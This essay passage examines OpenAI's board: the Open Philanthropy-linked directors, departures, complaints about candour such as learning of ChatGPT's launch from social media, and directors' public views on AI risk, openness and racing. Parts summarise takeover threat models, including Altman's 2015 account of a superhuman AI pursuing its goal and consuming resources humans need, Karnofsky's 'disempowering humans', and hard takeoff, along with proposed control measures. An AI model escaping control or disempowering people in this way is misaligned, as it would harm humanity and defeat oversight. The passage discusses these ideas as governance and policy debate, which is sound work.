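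A commenter on his essay replied that Open Philanthropy's arrangement had covered only three years and had long since expired, and that Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have forced the board to accept her. The commenter also objected to calling the research group "highly ideological". Fortune (2023) reported that Toner told the Wall Street Journal that Altman's firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, though anonymous sources told the newspaper that she and Altman had clashed often since she joined.

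Until the end of 2022, the supposed bloc was too small to pass a motion on its own. Karnofsky and Toner overlapped for a few weeks at most, so for nearly the whole period only two of the three served at once. Under the 2016 rules, two votes could not carry a motion even at the smallest valid meeting of a nine-member board. Two votes mattered more in 2023, when the board shrank to six, but Toner and McCauley still needed both D'Angelo and Sutskever to remove Altman.

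Accounts from people outside the supposed bloc support Toner's explanation. Zilis, who had no known tie to Open Philanthropy, also testified to concerns about Altman's candour. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman did not always tell the truth, and that Sutskever said he had been thinking about problems with Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. Loeber still has a point about recruitment, because in 2022 two of the six outside directors came from the same small professional network and OpenAI never explained how it had chosen either.

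### What the directors say they were not told

Outside directors depend on management for information. The clearest complaint about the period before the end of 2022 concerns the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch from social media and not from the company's leaders, the Daily Journal reported. Zilis also said that OpenAI did not inform the board beforehand. The two had no obvious reason to coordinate, though Musk's side relied on both at the trial.

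Toner said in her video deposition that she "was used to the board not being informed about things". She testified that throughout her time as a director Altman failed to give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. McCauley said that the directors came to have "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and listed lies and resistance to oversight among their concerns.

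Altman does not appear to have responded publicly about the ChatGPT launch. He could point out that OpenAI released it as a free research preview, built on a family of models it already offered to developers. The 2016 bylaws, which left out the safety clause he had promised Musk, also did not require him to tell the board about a release. But ChatGPT was a major launch, and a board that learned of it from social media could not ask questions beforehand.

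Zilis gave another example, unrelated to safety. While she was a director, management proposed a large energy deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had financial interests. Both men disclosed those interests and did not vote, but Zilis found the proposal "super out of left field" because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. She also thought the discussions lacked candour and substance. Brockman testified that the arrangement was a non-binding roadmap for future agreements.

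David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit's board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive. He was assuming that Musk's version of the facts was true.

### The departures

Karnofsky resigned in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic with her brother Dario. OpenAI made no announcement at the time, and Loeber could date the resignation only by comparing archived copies of its website, where Karnofsky's name disappeared between October and November.

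Three more outside directors left in 2023. Hoffman stepped down in January, according to his LinkedIn profile, and cited possible conflicts with his investments. The commenter on Loeber's essay, citing the news site Semafor, wrote that Altman had forced Hoffman out.

Zilis resigned on 23 March. Her reasons were unknown when Loeber wrote, but in texts produced at the trial she told a friend that she had to go because Musk's AI effort had "become well known" and he would be recruiting from OpenAI. Hurd left on 13 July to concentrate on his campaign for president. He had little choice, because US charities may not take part in election campaigns.

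OpenAI did not replace Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd. The commenter, citing the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, blamed a stalemate over nominations. The board was left with six directors, four of whom removed Altman that November. Loeber suggested that this would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. A seventh director might have changed another director's mind, but could not have blocked the removal alone, because four votes are still a majority of seven. With eight directors, the four would have needed a fifth vote.

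## What the directors said in public about the risks of AI

Altman, whom four directors removed in November 2023, had called AI a threat to human survival before OpenAI existed. Several of his fellow directors also spoke of grave risks. The directors disagreed about which danger was the worst, whether building the technology first would reduce that danger, and whether a company's own board could restrain the company.

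### The founders who feared AI and built it

Altman gave his fullest account in two essays in early 2015, months before he joined the board. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reprints both. He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It could be a threat without hating people, because programs pursue whatever measure of success their designers set, often in ways the designers did not predict. A very capable program might take the resources people live on to reach some unrelated goal. Altman compared this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria without ill will towards them. He thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, but that self-improving software could suddenly make progress very fast.

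In the second essay, Altman asked governments to regulate AI. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers might have to work on computers cut off from networks, get human approval for each round of self-improvement and let outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were among those who read drafts of the essay.

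That June, Altman told a conference that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Galef (2015) reported in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* that Altman said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to safety research if he were President Obama.

Emails released through Musk's lawsuit show that Altman was planning an AI laboratory by May 2015. On 25 May he told Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, whose essays had asked governments to supervise whoever built superhuman AI, was now proposing to build it himself. He promised that the project would obey and "aggressively support" all regulation,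 but a month later he suggested holding back a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way.

The founders' best argument in that email is that if nobody can stop the technology, careful people who refuse to work on it only leave it to others who may be less careful. But the argument assumes that a new laboratory will not make the existing ones hurry, and OpenAI's founders expected to compete with Google from the start.

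Musk had also acted on his fears before he joined the board, by giving $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on AI and its risks. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two other institutes in the field at about $1 million each, so his gift was about five times their combined annual budgets.

As a director, Musk worried at least as much about who would control AI as about its other risks. In February 2016 he told Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. Two months later, when a New York Times columnist's office asked him to respond to Mark Zuckerberg's criticism of his warnings, he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI to prevent any one company or person from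 holding AI's power.

Musk continued to warn about AI after he left the board. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and that July he launched a rival laboratory, xAI. Hagy (2023) observed in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* that Musk and Altman both thought AI could wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build it.

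At the trial in April 2026, Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" (Fortune, 2026). He compared it to a very smart child, whom parents cannot control once it grows up but can teach to be honest and good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also argued that the only safe course was to keep AI away from anyone trying to make money from it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, and that OpenAI's lawyer implied his safety concerns grew whenever someone else was in charge. Musk had sought majority ownership of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, which supports the lawyer's point about profit. But he was funding research on AI risk nine years before he sued, so he did not invent the fear for the trial.

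Brockman put more weight on the speed of change. In June 2018, as a director, he told a House hearing that AGI could transform the world so quickly that people would end up somewhere undesirable before they realised where they were heading. He also warned, in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, of a military arms race that would press countries to deploy AGI before checking that it was safe. He said nobody knew how hard it would be to make such systems follow their operators' values. He thought AGI might come sooner than most people expected, because the computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase. He recommended that governments start measuring AI progress as a first step towards international coordination.

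On a panel with Musk in September 2023, two months before he lost his seat, Brockman also defended early release as a safety measure. He said OpenAI had deployed ChatGPT partly because it could not work out in advance how people would misuse it, according to the transcript in Rev's *AI Safety Panel*. He added that decades of writing about intelligent machines had failed to predict anything like GPT-3. This argument is good where society can recover from the mistakes it discovers, but much weaker for the danger in Altman's essays, where the first serious failure could leave no chance to recover. Musk said on the same panel that people with the best of intentions could still create something bad, and gave the example of Einstein, who had not expected his physics to lead to nuclear weapons.

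### Openness in public and in private

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Musk and Altman, who were both directors. Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having few. Altman said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, just as people, most of whom are good, can collectively contain the rest. He said that nothing could counteract a single, far more powerful AI if it went wrong.

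Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay published days later, quotes the interview and attacks its central assumption, that somebody would be able to control such an AI. It argues that a careless developer already has an advantage over a careful one, because testing takes time. If the careful developer also publishes every discovery, the careless one can download the work and skip the tests. Openness makes sense if AI improves slowly, because many systems of similar strength could then keep one another in check. It fails in a "hard takeoff", where AI goes from below human ability to far above it very quickly and the first such system has no equals. Musk had called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and the essay concludes that if he is right, nobody should make it open source.

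On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is redacted sent Musk this essay, and he forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Sutskever, who apparently had no vote on the board yet, answered within the hour. He did not dispute the argument, and wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup".

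Three weeks after Altman's promise, at least two of the founders privately expected OpenAI not to keep it. They left some hints in public. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes OpenAI's website as saying that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for Wired which said that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. But in November 2016, before the tax returns first list him as a director, he praised open research at length to a Senate subcommittee. *Statement of Greg Brockman* says that publishing speeds up breakthroughs and attracts top scientists, and does not mention that OpenAI might later publish less.

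Sutskever's position was sound if the essay was right about the danger. The founders can be faulted for letting the public believe a simpler promise while it helped them hire. Sutskever kept to the founders' strategy of building AI to make it safe. After leaving OpenAI in 2024, he founded a laboratory called Safe Superintelligence.

### The case from philanthropy and policy research

Karnofsky came to AI from charity evaluation, having co-founded GiveWell, which looks for the most effective uses of donations. Its 2015 report showed how little money was going to work on AI risk. The case for treating AI risk as a leading cause depends on that neglect as well as the size of the danger. If only a few small institutes are working on a problem that could affect everyone, one more funder can make a large difference. Open Philanthropy used similar reasoning when it partnered with OpenAI.

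In 2022, the year after he left the board, Karnofsky published *AI could defeat all of us combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He described the threat as "AI systems disempowering humans entirely", which would lead to a future that had little to do with anything people value. He acknowledged that many readers found this hard to take seriously. In 2025 he went to work for Anthropic, which also develops AI.

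Toner approached the subject through public policy. She testified that most of her work at Georgetown concerns the "catastrophic risks" of AI, Local News Matters reported. In October 2023, while she was a director, she co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's products for being open to "jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safety rules. Hetzner (2024) wrote in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* that the paper described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. Altman told Toner that the paper's content concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

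Altman had some reason to complain, since directors seldom publish unfavourable comparisons of their own organisation during an investigation. But OpenAI had recruited Toner as an expert on AI policy, and her duty was to a charity whose mission was to benefit humanity. She would have been of little use to it if she could not discuss the company's weaknesses in her own field.

McCauley advised the Centre for the Governance of AI while she was a director. Her best-known statement is an article she wrote with Toner for the Economist in May 2024, six months after both had left the board. They argued that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

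### Benefits, access and national competition

Brockman made the best case for moving ahead with AI, although he was also among the founders who feared it. He told the Senate in 2016 that AI might double economic growth rates by 2035, and that the United States had a lead but "hardly a monopoly". Chinese teams had just won the top categories of an image-recognition contest run from Stanford. He argued that the strongest economy would eventually be the one that used AI the most, so the country had to lead in developing it. In 2018 he spoke of faster progress against disease and of self-driving cars that would save lives. On this view, delay also harms people, and a country that falls behind loses influence over how others use the technology.

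Will Hurd dealt with these questions as a congressman, three years before he joined the board. On 18 April 2018 he chaired a House subcommittee hearing on AI and public policy, the third in a series. One witness was Jack Clark of OpenAI (not the director Chris Clark). *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) concentrates on ethics, jobs and the need to measure and forecast progress. Hurd's role as chair shows that he took AI seriously as a matter of government, but it doesn't show how he ranked its dangers.

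Reid Hoffman's choices also favoured building AI. He backed OpenAI at its launch. While he was a director, his foundation invested in its for-profit arm and, in early 2022, he co-founded a rival company, Inflection AI. Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023, after he had left the board, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* mistakenly gives that as the founding date. People who are seriously concerned about safety can make such decisions, as Musk's and Altman's careers show.

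Adam D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in November 2023, but the vote is poor evidence of what he thought about AI. Toner said all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. Directors could reach that conclusion whether or not they expected AI to threaten humanity.

Shivon Zilis said little publicly about AI risk until she testified in May 2026, three years after leaving the board. She told the court that she read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a book about machines surpassing human intelligence, at 13 and went on to read it 10 to 15 times. She joined the board because few people were interested in pursuing AGI for the benefit of humanity. These details explain her interest in the mission better than her view of the risks. Chris Clark and Sue Yoon have made no well-known public statements on the subject.

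### Losing control, concentrated power or misuse

The directors' fears supported different policies. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI has reason to want few developers, slow progress and secrecy about dangerous methods. If the main fear is a dictatorship, the preferred policy is many developers and wide access, which also gives criminals and terrorists powerful tools.

Karnofsky wrote mainly about the risk of losing control of AI. Musk feared both that and concentrated power, and his co-founders came to fear the power he might hold himself. According to Bloomberg Government, Altman testified in May 2026 that when the co-founders asked Musk in 2017 what would happen to his control after he died, Musk suggested he might pass it to his children.

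Altman's emphasis has shifted since 2015. His essays then were mostly about machines that escape human control, though they also covered deliberate misuse. In a speech in India in early 2026, when he was back on the board, he said that spreading AI widely was essential for safety and that centralising it risked ruin. According to the summary in Digital Watch Observatory's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he also warned that people could use openly available biology models to create pathogens. The two points are hard to reconcile unless society spreads some kinds of AI and restricts others. That August he repeated his worry about a handful of companies or people controlling AI, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The warning fits his 2015 emails, but he now runs one of the few companies that could control it.

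### Whether building it first helps

OpenAI's founders knew that a race to build AGI could defeat their purpose in joining it. Brockman told the House in 2018 that any AGI project should leave enough time to get safety right. He cited the promise in OpenAI's Charter to assist, rather than compete with, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The promise would help only if OpenAI was willing to judge that a rival was ahead and took safety seriously.

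In November 2025, Altman still described AI as an inevitable wave of continuous progress, according to *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* (Axios, 2025). He backed a slowdown ten months later, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 arguing that companies needed to pace the development of their most advanced models. Musk wrote on X, "Dario is right", and Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports that Altman ruled out a stock-market listing that year because OpenAI had too much safety work to do.

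Altman could say this without abandoning his 2015 view, because slowing a technology is different from stopping it. Amodei's plan also relies on the old reasoning, with China in place of the Google of Altman's email. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as they led authoritarian countries, chiefly China, or less careful projects would overtake them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they did not, the call for a slowdown was just a bid to shape regulation in their favour.

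### Whether a company's board can restrain it

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg that the board could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him that November, but he returned as chief executive within days, after employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire them.

Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. But their experience led them to conclude that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as giving their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance that pressure.

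One failure does not prove the general rule. Toner blamed the firing on Altman's dishonesty, and if his conduct was the problem, the same structure might have worked under a more candid chief executive. But the threat to resign and Microsoft's offer would have been just as effective whatever the reason for the firing, and directors could not prevent either one by voting. Toner also testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that OpenAI and Microsoft had created to review risky models before release.

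Musk's criticism of OpenAI goes further than Toner's and McCauley's. Axios reported that when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court what he knew about the company's safety protocols, he replied that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. The same reasoning would apply to xAI, his own for-profit company.

By September 2026 Altman also supported oversight from outside the board. Amodei had proposed giving independent evaluators ongoing access to AI companies, with offices, badges and company laptops, to monitor safety practices. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He welcomed federal safety standards too, but said the company did not need to wait for a law. In his second essay of 2015 he had already asked for outside code reviews and regular demonstrations to regulators.
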